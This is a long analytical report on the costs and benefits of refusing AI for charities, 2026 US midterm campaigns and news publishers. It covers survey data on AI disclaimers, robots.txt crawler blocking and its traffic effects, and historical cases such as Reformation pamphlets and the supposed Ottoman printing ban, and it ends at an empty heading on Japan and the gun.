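Gains might also be small because writing seldom limits a charity's income. Drafting an appeal in ten minutes instead of two hours raises no more money unless the appeal is better or the charity uses the saved time well. Charities also partly compete for donations, and when nearly all of them draft appeals with the same few tools, they gain no advantage over one another. Virtuous asked mainly about organisations' abilities, not their share of donations, so competition can explain only part of the result.

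The 7% figure is rough in any case, because few of the organisations track results and most were reporting an impression. Virtuous also found that small organisations reported moderate impact slightly more often than large ones (41% against 34%), but with 346 respondents a gap of that size could easily be chance. The survey also predates the more capable agents of 2026.

As of late 2025, a charity that refused AI had probably not fallen far behind most other charities. The few organisations with major gains were a greater threat if they sought the same donors, because some could research twice as many potential donors as before.

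### What voters do when they learn that AI made it

Americans are wary of AI in general. In a Siena University and New York Times poll from May 2026, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 16% of registered voters called it mostly good and 35% mostly bad. Among Democrats, 14% called it mostly good and 42% mostly bad, compared with 22% and 27% among Republicans. The same AI-made advertisement may therefore lose a campaign more trust among Democrats than among Republicans.

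Researchers have to show people campaign material to learn how much support a campaign will lose by using AI, because general dislike of AI doesn't predict the loss. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested realistic political advertisements, adding AI disclaimers of varying wording and size to some of them, as its *Disclosed But Not Understood* describes. Viewers trusted an advertisement less when it carried a disclaimer, even if its makers had used no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. A prominent disclaimer made people pay closer attention and accept less of the message. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that such labels hurt the candidates who used them, as Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reported.

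The AAPC's members have to add these disclaimers, so the association has an interest in showing that the disclaimers do harm. The design still looks sensible, and the finding about ordinary advertisements is useful because it separates the effect of the label from the effect of the technology. Viewers were reacting against the announcement that AI was involved, so a campaign that uses AI without anyone finding out avoids this penalty.

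Campaigns often don't have to disclose that they used AI. At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign advertisements, but according to FiftyPlusOne, most of those laws require a label only when the advertisement shows a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and many apply only in the last two or three months before an election. A campaign can lawfully have AI write its script without telling voters. A group that volunteers this information loses trust, while a less scrupulous rival that stays silent about the same kind of script does not.

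Labels on written arguments seem to do much less damage. Hedrih (2026), *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies were equally persuasive whether the label credited AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. The messages covered issues such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, and the result may not hold for other kinds of issues.

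People can even be easier to persuade in conversation when they think they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot took its opinions to be fixed and saw little point in trying to change them, so they argued back less. They also changed their own minds more. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to the other side's view, and more willing to share it, when they thought AI had written the message.

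These findings conflict less than they seem to. The advertisement studies mainly measured trust and used videos, where AI suggests fakery. The studies of written messages measured whether people accepted an argument, which they can judge without trusting the sender. A voter can find an argument convincing and still think less of the campaign for having AI write it. That may not matter to a candidate who needs votes in a single election, but it should matter a good deal to a charity that needs the same people to give again next year. Exercise schedules are also a mild subject, and someone whose farm borders the proposed data centre may object more to hearing from a bot.

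Some of the penalty comes from persuasion itself, whoever does it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain considered political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it set out to persuade. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. Experiments that pay people to finish a conversation can't detect this avoidance, which reduces the number of people willing to start another. A group with a very persuasive AI could therefore have fewer people for it to talk to.

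Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants in their donation experiment whether they were talking to an AI, so the experiment shows how well AI raises money when its use isn't disclosed, but not how disclosure would have affected donations. A charity could measure that by splitting its mailing list at random, telling one half that AI helped write the appeal, and comparing the gifts. A small charity would struggle to get a clear answer. With 2,000 supporters, of whom 5% usually give, it would expect 50 gifts from each half. Even if disclosure lost a third of the donors in one half, the difference could easily look like chance.

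### When refusing is part of the message

Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, publicly promised on 30 November 2026 not to use generative AI in its content. It made the promise in *Food & Water Watch's Promise to You* (DiFelice, 2026), subtitled "No AI Slop", and tied it to its campaign for a moratorium on AI data centres. In its petition to Congress, the group argues that data centres push up electricity bills, use too much water, and worsen the climate crisis by increasing fossil fuel pollution.

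The pledge makes sense for this group even if its leaders think AI writes well. Its supporters joined partly because they dislike data centres, and an AI-written email asking them to help stop one would look absurd. Using AI would badly damage their trust in the group, while faster drafting would help it only modestly. Refusing AI may also bring in donations. In a banner on the same page as the pledge, the group says the fight against data centres is working and asks readers to give.

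The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), which has a different cause, also refuses to use AI to generate publications, images, emails or social media posts. It cites environmental and social harm, inaccuracy, bias and data security, and adds that its standing depends on verifiable sources and original writing. The argument about its standing would hold even if data centres ran on clean energy. IATP also rules out using AI-generated material as a research source or a basis for analysis.

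Food & Water Watch's promise to keep AI out of the content it publishes leaves open whether staff may use AI to search planning records or clean up a spreadsheet. The European campaign group WeMove Europe covers both internal use and publication in its *AI Policy*. It welcomes AI as a help with creative work inside the organisation, holds its staff responsible for everything it shares, and does not expect to publish material to which AI has significantly contributed. It promises to say so if it ever does.

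### The 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, one party used AI freely in public while the other mostly held back. Political consultants in general had adopted the technology quickly. Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds* reports that 59% of consultants in the AAPC's 2025 survey used it at least a few times a week. By March 2026, more than eight in ten used it weekly and nearly six in ten used it daily, according to the AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026).

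Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that 64% of Republican consultants in the AAPC survey used AI every day, compared with 49% of Democrats. The survey had only 213 respondents. Even if they were split evenly between the parties, the margin of error on that 15-point gap would be about 13 points, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

The parties differed more in how they used AI. Four consultants and newsletter writers surveyed 68 campaign professionals, and Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that Republicans used AI to create content at about twice the Democratic rate, while Democrats had more rules for it. The sample was tiny, but the finding matches what campaigns did in public. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that 74% of the same 68 people thought AI would be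 essential to compete within an election or two.

The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for writing code, analysing data and other tasks. An official told Axios that Gemini fitted the committee's existing tools and that staff had used AI more under the policy. The committee was therefore restricting its staff's use of AI rather than abstaining. Axios also found that Democrats, with few exceptions, were keeping AI out of their advertisements.

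Republicans have used AI heavily in their campaigns. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Senate candidate in Georgia, released a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation) of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff saying he has only seen a farm on Instagram. In June 2026, according to FiftyPlusOne, a Trump-aligned group announced a six-figure campaign in Texas built around a fake James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" in a dress.

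Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads during the midterms, and Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads, as Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, which must therefore have been about $62,000 at most. The $187 million mostly shows how much these campaigns were willing to spend promoting AI-generated ads. Much of it would presumably have promoted conventional ads if AI had not existed.

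Republicans then lost heavily at every level of the ballot, and Talarico won in Texas. According to National Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements.

A year earlier, Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had judged Republicans best placed to exploit the technology and suggested that this could give them a systematic advantage. It was right about who would use AI most, but the election result doesn't show whether they gained an advantage from it. The losing side may have done better than it would have without AI. For example, Talarico might have won by more if nobody had used AI to fake him singing.

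Many other things moved voters that year. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and this one was defending its majorities during a war with Iran. *Elections Across U.S. Are Clear Rebuke of Unchecked AI Data Center Buildout* (Gladstone, 2026), which Food & Water Watch published the day after the vote, attributes the results to voters' anger at data centres and at Trump's agenda. The group has an interest in that explanation, but if it is even partly right, AI hurt Republicans as an issue, which is separate from how well it worked for them as a campaign tool. Campaigns that expect to lose may also take more risks with their advertising, in which case the prospect of defeat led to some of the AI advertisements, rather than the advertisements leading to defeat.

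To isolate the effect, someone would have to compare similar places where the kind of advertisement was chosen at random. For example, a party could show an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen towns and a conventional one with the same message in others.

Democrats mostly left AI-made advertisements to Republicans and still won the election. Their win counts against a strong version of the argument for adoption, that a side must lose if it leaves a tool to its rivals. Leaving the advertisements to Republicans may still have hurt Democrats, and the result can't show how they would have done without any AI, because they did not refuse it altogether.

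Campaigns probably gave up less by refusing AI for advertisements than for most other uses. In an AAPC survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, only 15% of consultants named creative content as a valuable use of AI. Republicans told Axios that AI made advertisements cheaper and easier to produce, but a campaign that has to spend millions to get an advertisement seen gains relatively little from saving on production. It also takes on any distrust that an AI label brings and, as some Republican operatives warned Axios, the risk that voters who spot a fake will decide that the people behind it are dishonest.

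Uses of AI that voters don't see do little damage to trust unless they leak or the campaign mishandles people's data. Republican strategists were polling simulated voters with a tool called Aaru, which they found much faster and cheaper than a traditional poll, and scanning millions of social media sites a day for shifts in opinion with another called EyesOver. The party's Senate campaign committee used AI to analyse data and find new small donors. The benefits of these uses are harder to check from outside than those of visible ones. One strategist called EyesOver "crazy accurate", but this is a customer's opinion rather than a test result.

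Democrats also used AI for much of this kind of work, though they used it less, so the midterms provide very little evidence of what a campaign would lose by giving it up. That loss could be growing. According to the Campaign Trend Podcast, larger consulting firms are pulling ahead of smaller ones in their use of agents, and the gap may be wider by 2028. A small group that keeps AI out of everything it publishes can tell its supporters so and perhaps benefit. If it also refuses AI for research and data analysis, few people outside the group will notice, and its staff will have to do more by hand than their opponents.

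## News organisations: refusing the tools and refusing the crawlers

A newsroom has to decide whether to use AI in its own reporting and, separately, whether to let AI companies read what it publishes.

### Refusing AI in reporting

Many American newspapers already publish AI-written text. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of 1,500 newspapers, by Russell and colleagues, which found that about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated. The newspapers rarely disclosed this use of AI, which was most common at smaller, local ones. The figure leaves out newsrooms that use AI only to transcribe interviews or search documents, because those uses don't show in the finished text.

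A newsroom that refuses AI probably loses the most when it has to search documents. Suppose a source leaks a million pages. One reporter reading a page a minute, 40 hours a week, would need eight years to read them all, and a team of 20 would need about five months. If a language model picked out the 2,000 pages most worth reading, one reporter could read those in a week. A keyword search is also fast, but it finds only the words the reporter thought of, whereas a language model may spot a bribe described in the emails as a thank-you.

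The danger is that the model may not find the right source. Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. Of the 1,497 errors, 71.5% came from finding nothing relevant or from finding a different source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. When the researchers added a false detail to some of the questions, the accuracy of the four models they tested fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. A reporter who asks which emails show the mayor approving a payment may therefore get a confident answer even if the mayor never approved one.

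A leaked archive is much smaller than the web, so a model searching it should miss less. The reporter can also catch a false lead by opening the original document, but this won't reveal documents the model never returned.

A newsroom that leaves an archive unread is much like the food bank, since its readers lose an investigation but a rival doesn't necessarily gain one. It can lose ground to rivals when several papers have the same files and the first to publish gets the audience.

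Asking a chatbot for background carries a different risk, that of getting a wrong answer. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to an account by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, also titled *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The best chatbots of early 2026 got over 90% of Suzgun and colleagues' multiple-choice questions right, but in a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

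Readers can react only to AI use they know about. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article on the trade site The Media Copilot, carries a notice that AI drafted it and editors then revised it, but few newspapers are so open. In the campaign experiments, AI labels lowered trust in advertisements but did little harm to written arguments. Labels may do more harm to news reports than to arguments, because readers have to take most of the facts in a report on trust.

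Under the contest model, a newsroom might have reason to refuse AI for writing but accept it for searching. If AI drafting raises a newsroom's output by a tenth, the gain disappears once objections reduce its effective effort by about 9%. If AI lets a reporter search ten times as many documents, it would take a 90% reduction to cancel the gain, and readers are probably less inclined to object to a search.

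A newsroom can also make it a selling point that people write all its articles. Suzgun and colleagues cite surveys in which about half of the American adults who use chatbots for news said they had seen information they thought was inaccurate, and about a third said they found it hard to tell what is true. Large publishers seem to have focused on work that AI can't easily copy. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compares the web pages of 30 large news sites with those of 100 leading retailers. After ChatGPT's release, interactive elements grew 68% more on the news sites, while the amount of article text, judging by the pages' code, fell by 31% relative to the retailers. Advertisements for editorial jobs also held up better than those for other jobs at the same publishers.

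However, readers can't check a promise that people wrote everything, and few will pay extra for sports scores written up by a person. Refusal is also hardest for the small papers that use AI text most. If a paper with two reporters can't send one to a planning board meeting, the only coverage its readers can get may be an AI summary. Such a paper could still promise that people write its investigations, while openly using AI for the summaries.

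### How a site asks crawlers to stay away

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. AI companies use some crawlers to gather text for training models and others to look up pages when a user asks a question. Site owners usually refuse crawlers with a plain text file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994.

1. Before it collects any pages, a cooperative crawler requests robots.txt from the top level of the site. If the site has no such file, the crawler may assume that everything is open.
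2. The crawler looks for its own name on a line beginning "User-agent". OpenAI's training crawler, for example, goes by GPTBot.
3. The lines below the name set out the rules. "Disallow: /" asks the crawler to stay off the whole site. Other lines can open or close particular folders, or ask for a delay between requests.
4. The crawler complies or ignores the request. Nothing in the file can stop it.

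A publisher that wants to refuse AI crawlers has to know their names. A site that bars only GPTBot still admits ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for individual users, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI developers train on. Some publishers deliberately bar training crawlers while admitting those for search and answers. FT Strategies counts 23 of 70 publishers doing this and describes it as the emerging default.

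Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, went further in May 2026 and now disallows every bot it has not approved. Its list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers disallow all bots by default, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

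Major AI companies mostly respect robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies that found crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeying it. However, Deck reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, has used disguised crawlers to get around it. According to Abu-Fadel, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests to some 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That small share still amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or around 1,000 a day for each property, which is plenty to keep up with the rules.

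A publisher that doubts a crawler will follow its instructions can set its server to refuse the connection. Local News Matters, a small outlet in the San Francisco Bay Area, turned to a technical block after bots ignored its robots.txt (Nakashima, 2026, *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*). The magazine publisher People Inc. now blocks more than 30,000 bots this way.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee proposed a single robots.txt entry that would opt a site out of AI training by every participating company. Anthropic has begun to support it, OpenAI and Google have said they will, and Microsoft backs a broader version. Meta has made no commitment. The entry does not cover pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a question. Abu-Fadel also quotes a critic who points out that the companies have not promised to stop buying text from other people's scrapers.

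### What blocking did to traffic

Publishers block AI crawlers partly to protect their audience, but those that did so seem to have lost some of it. Of the 30 news sites Zhao and Berman studied, 24 eventually disallowed an AI crawler, mostly in the second half of 2023. The researchers used archived robots.txt files to find the week each site first did so. Because the sites blocked at different times, they could compare the change in each one's weekly visits with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not blocked yet or never did. This staggered difference-in-differences design cancels out anything that affects all the sites alike, such as a slow month for news. It assumes the blockers' traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel with the rest, as it had in the weeks before they blocked.

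In the six weeks after blocking, visits fell by an estimated 7.1% relative to the comparison sites in data from the traffic tracker SimilarWeb, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 13%. Since these data might include some bots, the researchers also used Comscore's browsing records from a panel of American households. The estimated loss there was 6.3%, but the interval ran from a 14% loss to a 2% gain.

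In their checks, Zhao and Berman found that 19 of the 24 blockers changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around that time, and that falling traffic did not predict which sites would block. When they assigned made-up blocking dates at random, the apparent effects centred on zero.

The result is still shaky. Only six sites never blocked, and the estimate stops being statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. PPC Land reported that an earlier version of the paper, with data to June 2025, put the loss at 23%. The current version's data stop in May 2024, when Google began putting AI-written answers above its search results, so it can't show how large the loss from blocking is now.

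The cause is also uncertain. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. This is hard to reconcile with a loss within six weeks in 2023, because few readers arrived through chatbots then, and editing robots.txt did not undo a model's earlier training on a newspaper's articles.

Smaller publishers may lose nothing. Among the 500 largest news sites, the researchers found the loss in the top 50. For sites ranked 101 to 500, they estimated a gain of about 2%, which could easily be chance.

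A 7% loss matters to a large publisher, but it doesn't rule out blocking. A publisher that earns $20 million a year from web advertising would lose $1.4 million if the loss lasted all year and revenue fell by the same percentage. If blocking helped it win a licence worth more than that, the publisher would still gain overall.

### Whether worse sources fill the gap

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than disreputable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap for GPTBot alone.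 Among outlets with high factual standards, 55.4% disallowed it, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards.

ADM+S, an Australian research centre, warns that if AI companies honour these requests, their answers will lack high-quality sources. That would happen only if the facts in the blocked articles were also missing from other good sources, bad sources replaced those articles, and the AI companies did not make up for the loss by filtering their data or paying for access.

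Reputable and misinformation sites differ less in how often they refuse crawlers' requests than in what their robots.txt files disallow. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also requested each homepage under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse. Reputable sites refused an older Anthropic crawler more often than misinformation sites did (18.0% compared with 10.2%).

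Training data does seem to have changed a little. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and found that text from outlets with high factual standards had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26% of the total. The fall is steep, but the share was already tiny, and comparing two releases can't show that blocking caused it. The proportion of FineWeb that scored well for educational quality rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

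Answers about current events depend more on what a chatbot can look up. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it but still got 90.4% of the questions on BBC stories right. GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and scored 85.0%. Both must have found most of the facts elsewhere. Grok 4 cited the BBC most and scored 95.0%, so the block may have made the other two less accurate, though the chatbots differ in many other ways.

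The outlets that replaced the BBC were mostly respectable. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools. The BBC appeared in none of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT relied most on the Guardian, which appeared in 58% of its answers, followed by Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. The test was small, but it suggests that users got a narrower range of news, with little sign that they got misinformation. The BBC had no chance to reach these users through ChatGPT's answers, which is a serious loss for a broadcaster that exists to inform the public.

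Blocking crawlers does not always keep a publisher out of AI answers. Tobitt (2026) points out in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cited the BBC for 36% of IPPR's queries, even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. The marketing firm BuzzStream examined 4 million citations by ChatGPT and Google's AI products and found only a weak link between blocking crawlers and being cited less, according to PPC Land.

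Chatbots are most likely to draw on bad sources where good ones are scarce. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about stories linked to the Kremlin. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers attributed these references to "data voids", subjects on which little credible information exists. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, warns that hostile states may be targeting these voids.

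Suzgun and colleagues found a similar pattern where no propaganda was involved. On questions about BBC Hindi stories, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and their answers were 79% accurate, compared with 89% to 91% for the other regions. Cases where the chatbots found no source at all were also concentrated in questions about very local details.

The effect of a block depends on who else has the story. If the BBC blocks a crawler, dozens of other outlets still report the speeches it covers. But if the only newspaper at a county zoning hearing on a data centre blocks it, a chatbot asked about the project may have only the developer's press release to draw on. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites research consistent with this pattern, which found that opt-outs leave AI systems' general knowledge intact but weaken their knowledge of specialised subjects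 when major publishers withdraw.

### Licences and lawsuits

A licence lets a publisher get paid and still appear in AI answers. Licensing often works together with blocking, because an AI company has less reason to pay for pages it can take for free. A Dow Jones executive told Nieman Lab that the new policy signals to outsiders that they must negotiate for access.

A publisher whose facts are easy to find elsewhere has little bargaining power in that negotiation. Claude's score without the BBC shows how little an AI company may need any one outlet for daily news. The only outlet covering a county is harder to replace, but an AI company may not care enough about the county to pay. Exclusive investigations and a large archive give a publisher more bargaining power.

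Licences may also shift attention between publishers. The Guardian, which has licensed its work to AI companies, was ChatGPT's most common source, while the BBC was not among its sources. But the Guardian also appeared in 53% of Gemini's answers, so a deal with ChatGPT's owner probably doesn't fully explain its lead. IPPR wants the government to help set up collective licences so that more publishers get a share.

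Publishers can also sue, or threaten to. The BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in 2025, and News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, says that AI companies can pay for its journalism "or we'll sue you". A lawsuit can seek payment for past copying, which a block cannot undo. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that now bar Common Crawl. But a lawsuit takes money and years, and a local paper without enough of either may have to rely on a technical block.

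## Earlier refusals: the printing press and the gun

Newspapers began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers only in 2023, so nobody knows what they will have lost by refusing in fifty years. Some much older refusals ended long ago, so their outcomes can be studied. Catholic writers in the 1520s mostly kept out of the popular pamphlet trade, the Ottoman sultans supposedly banned printing, Japan's rulers turned away from the gun, and the Moriori of the Chatham Islands kept their law against killing when armed invaders landed. People cite these stories both for and against refusing a technology, usually in simpler versions than the evidence supports.

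### Catholic writers and the cheap pamphlet

The Catholic Church was one of the printing industry's biggest early customers, as Rubin (2012) points out in *Printing and Protestants*. It used the press for indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. But after Martin Luther began attacking Church teaching and abuses in 1517, most Catholic writers avoided using German pamphlets, which cost about as much as a hen, to argue about doctrine with ordinary people.

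Thomas Murner, a Franciscan friar, was one of the few who did reply, and he explained why the others were reluctant. In five anonymous pamphlets against Luther, published in Strasbourg between November 1520 and February 1521, he argued that nobody should dispute matters of faith before the ignorant common people, just as a city council should not discuss its business in public. Edwards (1994), in *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther*, calls this the Catholic dilemma. Catholics who wrote pamphlets telling the public to stay out of the argument also invited them into it, and had to explain Luther's ideas to refute them. If Catholics said nothing, German readers would be left with Luther's side. Murner apparently even translated one of Luther's fiercest attacks on the Church into German.

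Luther's side did not share these scruples. Presses in German-speaking lands issued more than 6,000 pamphlet editions between 1520 and 1526, conservatively estimated at more than 6.6 million copies. Most promoted the Reformation. The table gives Edwards' counts of printings in German, including reprints but not Luther's Bible.

| Years | All works by Luther | Luther's works against Catholics | Catholic works against the reformers |
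|---|---|---|---|
| 1518–1524 | 1,310 | 544 | 122 |
| 1525–1529 | 560 | 163 | 188 |
| 1530–1534 | 326 | 159 | 110 |
| 1535–1539 | 200 | 102 | 94 |
| 1540–1544 | 155 | 60 | 34 |

Over the whole period, Luther outpublished all his Catholic opponents together by nearly five to one. That comparison overstates his lead, because it includes his sermons and devotional works but leaves out similar Catholic ones. Counting only attacks on the other side, he still led by more than four to one in the first seven years. Catholic writers published more of these attacks than he did from 1525 to 1529, but by then the pamphlet boom was ending. Between 1518 and 1525, the next 17 leading reformers added 807 printings in German to Luther's own.

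Catholics' reluctance to publish explains only part of this lead. Duke Georg of Saxony, a firm Catholic, had barred his printers from publishing the reformers since 1521. In 1524 the Leipzig city council told him that the printers were in danger of losing their homes and livelihoods, because readers wanted the banned works and would not take Catholic ones even as gifts. More Catholic pamphlets might therefore have gone unsold.

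The duke's ban ruined his own printers' trade without keeping Luther out of print, because printers in other cities could easily supply what Leipzig's no longer did. Leipzig's printings of Luther fell from 156 in the five years to 1520 to 15 in the next five. Over the same period, Wittenberg's rose from 113 to 300 and Augsburg's from 125 to 272.

Georg did more for his cause when he used the press himself. He supported several Catholic writers, and in the 1530s Leipzig and Dresden, both in his lands, printed over half of all Catholic polemics in German. The presses of Cologne, a major Catholic centre, printed 85% of their Catholic polemics in Latin. After Georg died in 1539, his territory turned Protestant and Catholic writers lost the Leipzig and Dresden presses.

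Printing seems to have helped the Reformation spread, but its effect is hard to isolate because cities with a press tended to be larger and to have more readers, and might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin therefore estimates the effect using each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented his press in about 1450. Printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, and Rubin assumes that distance affected a city's religion only by making an early press more or less likely. On that assumption, having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600. In the published version, Rubin (2014), the last figure is 29 points or more. The assumption is open to doubt, since a city's distance from Mainz also affected its trade and politics.

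Competition among printers also mattered. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, found that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printing firms were in business just before Luther's protest, and cities where the ideas spread most were more likely to pass laws committing themselves to public schooling and welfare, as the economists explain in an article for LSE. Rival printers cut their prices and then looked for something different to sell. A rich city might have attracted both printers and reformers, so Dittmar and Seabold also studied printers' deaths, which changed the amount of competition by chance, and found the same relationship.

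These findings compare cities, so they can't show how many Catholics would have stayed if their writers had used German sooner. Cologne printed more than almost anywhere and remained Catholic. Historians also disagree about how much pamphlets could influence people when perhaps 5% of Germans could read. Some give more credit to sermons and pictures, although preachers got much of their material from print. Mattheus Zell, a preacher in Strasbourg, taught Luther's ideas aloud to more than 3,000 people.

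Murner also had reason to fear public argument. Luther could not control how people read him, and from 1524 the reformers quarrelled in print over the Lord's Supper, which delighted Catholics. Reprints of Luther's works then declined, and his audience was increasingly in northern and central Germany. If Catholic writers had fully joined the public argument, they would have accepted that the public could judge doctrine, which many of them thought would destroy the authority they were defending.

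Catholics did make more use of the press later. Catholic polemics in German rose from 34 printings in the early 1540s to 67 between 1550 and 1555. Peter Canisius, a Jesuit, published the first of his popular catechisms in 1555, and they went through some 200 editions in his lifetime. Such books, along with new schools and a good deal of force, helped Catholic rulers win back much of Austria and Poland. The Church could compete again, but it did not recover everything it had lost, and most of northern Germany stayed Protestant.

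### The Ottoman ban that nobody can find

In a popular version of Ottoman history, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, Selim I banned it again in 1515, and the empire fell behind Europe as a result. The usual explanations are religious conservatism and the interests of scribes.

Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the earliest claim of a ban to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz, retells the search. Schwartz could find only two of the four decrees that later writers mention. One, from 1588, required officials to let European merchants sell books in Arabic. The other, from 1727, permitted Ibrahim Müteferrika to print. In the late 17th century, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war denied that any ban existed, though he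 acknowledged that people commonly believed in one. The story survived because Europeans liked to think the East inferior and Ottoman reformers in the 19th century could use it to argue for limiting the influence of religion.

While presses multiplied in Europe, some Ottoman subjects were also printing. According to Sabev's *The Müteferrika Press* (2025), Jews in the empire had presses from the second half of the 15th century, and Armenians and Greeks followed. In the 1690s, someone was printing tax receipts in Arabic script from wooden blocks. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) suggests it was either the government or forgers.

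Muslims began printing books in Turkish only in the late 1720s, when Müteferrika's press opened with official support. Even so, Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking lands to the nineteenth century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, many new presses would probably have opened soon after the sultan gave permission.

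Some economists still think the state held printing back. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that the sultans regulated it heavily because religious authorities helped them collect taxes, and cheap books would have weakened those authorities. The sultans adopted firearms quickly, which suggests they did not dislike new technology as such. In the paper's model, a ruler's income is proportional to θe^(γθ), where θ is how productively people may use the technology and γ is its effect on the ruler's legitimacy. Suppose, to exaggerate, that free use would triple the country's output, so that θ can run from 1 (no use) to 3. If γ is −0.5, the ruler's income is highest at θ = 2, where it is 21% higher than with no use, compared with 10% higher under free use. The ruler therefore allows some uses and forbids others. If γ is below −1, the ruler forbids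 them all. A refusal can thus raise the ruler's income while making everybody else poorer.

Historians also dispute the size of any loss. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* argues that slow adoption of the press held back education, with lasting effects. Shafir, in *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, describes an empire that knew about print and chose to copy by hand, yet had cheap pamphlets, fierce public quarrels and celebrity authors. One of them, al-Nābulusī of Damascus, wrote at least 280 books, mostly pamphlets, which circulated as far as Sarajevo and Baghdad. Ottoman scribes made fewer books than European printers, but readers could still take part in public argument. Anyone who cites the ban as a lesson about AI is relying on decrees that probably never existed and on a loss that historians still dispute.

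### Japan and the gun

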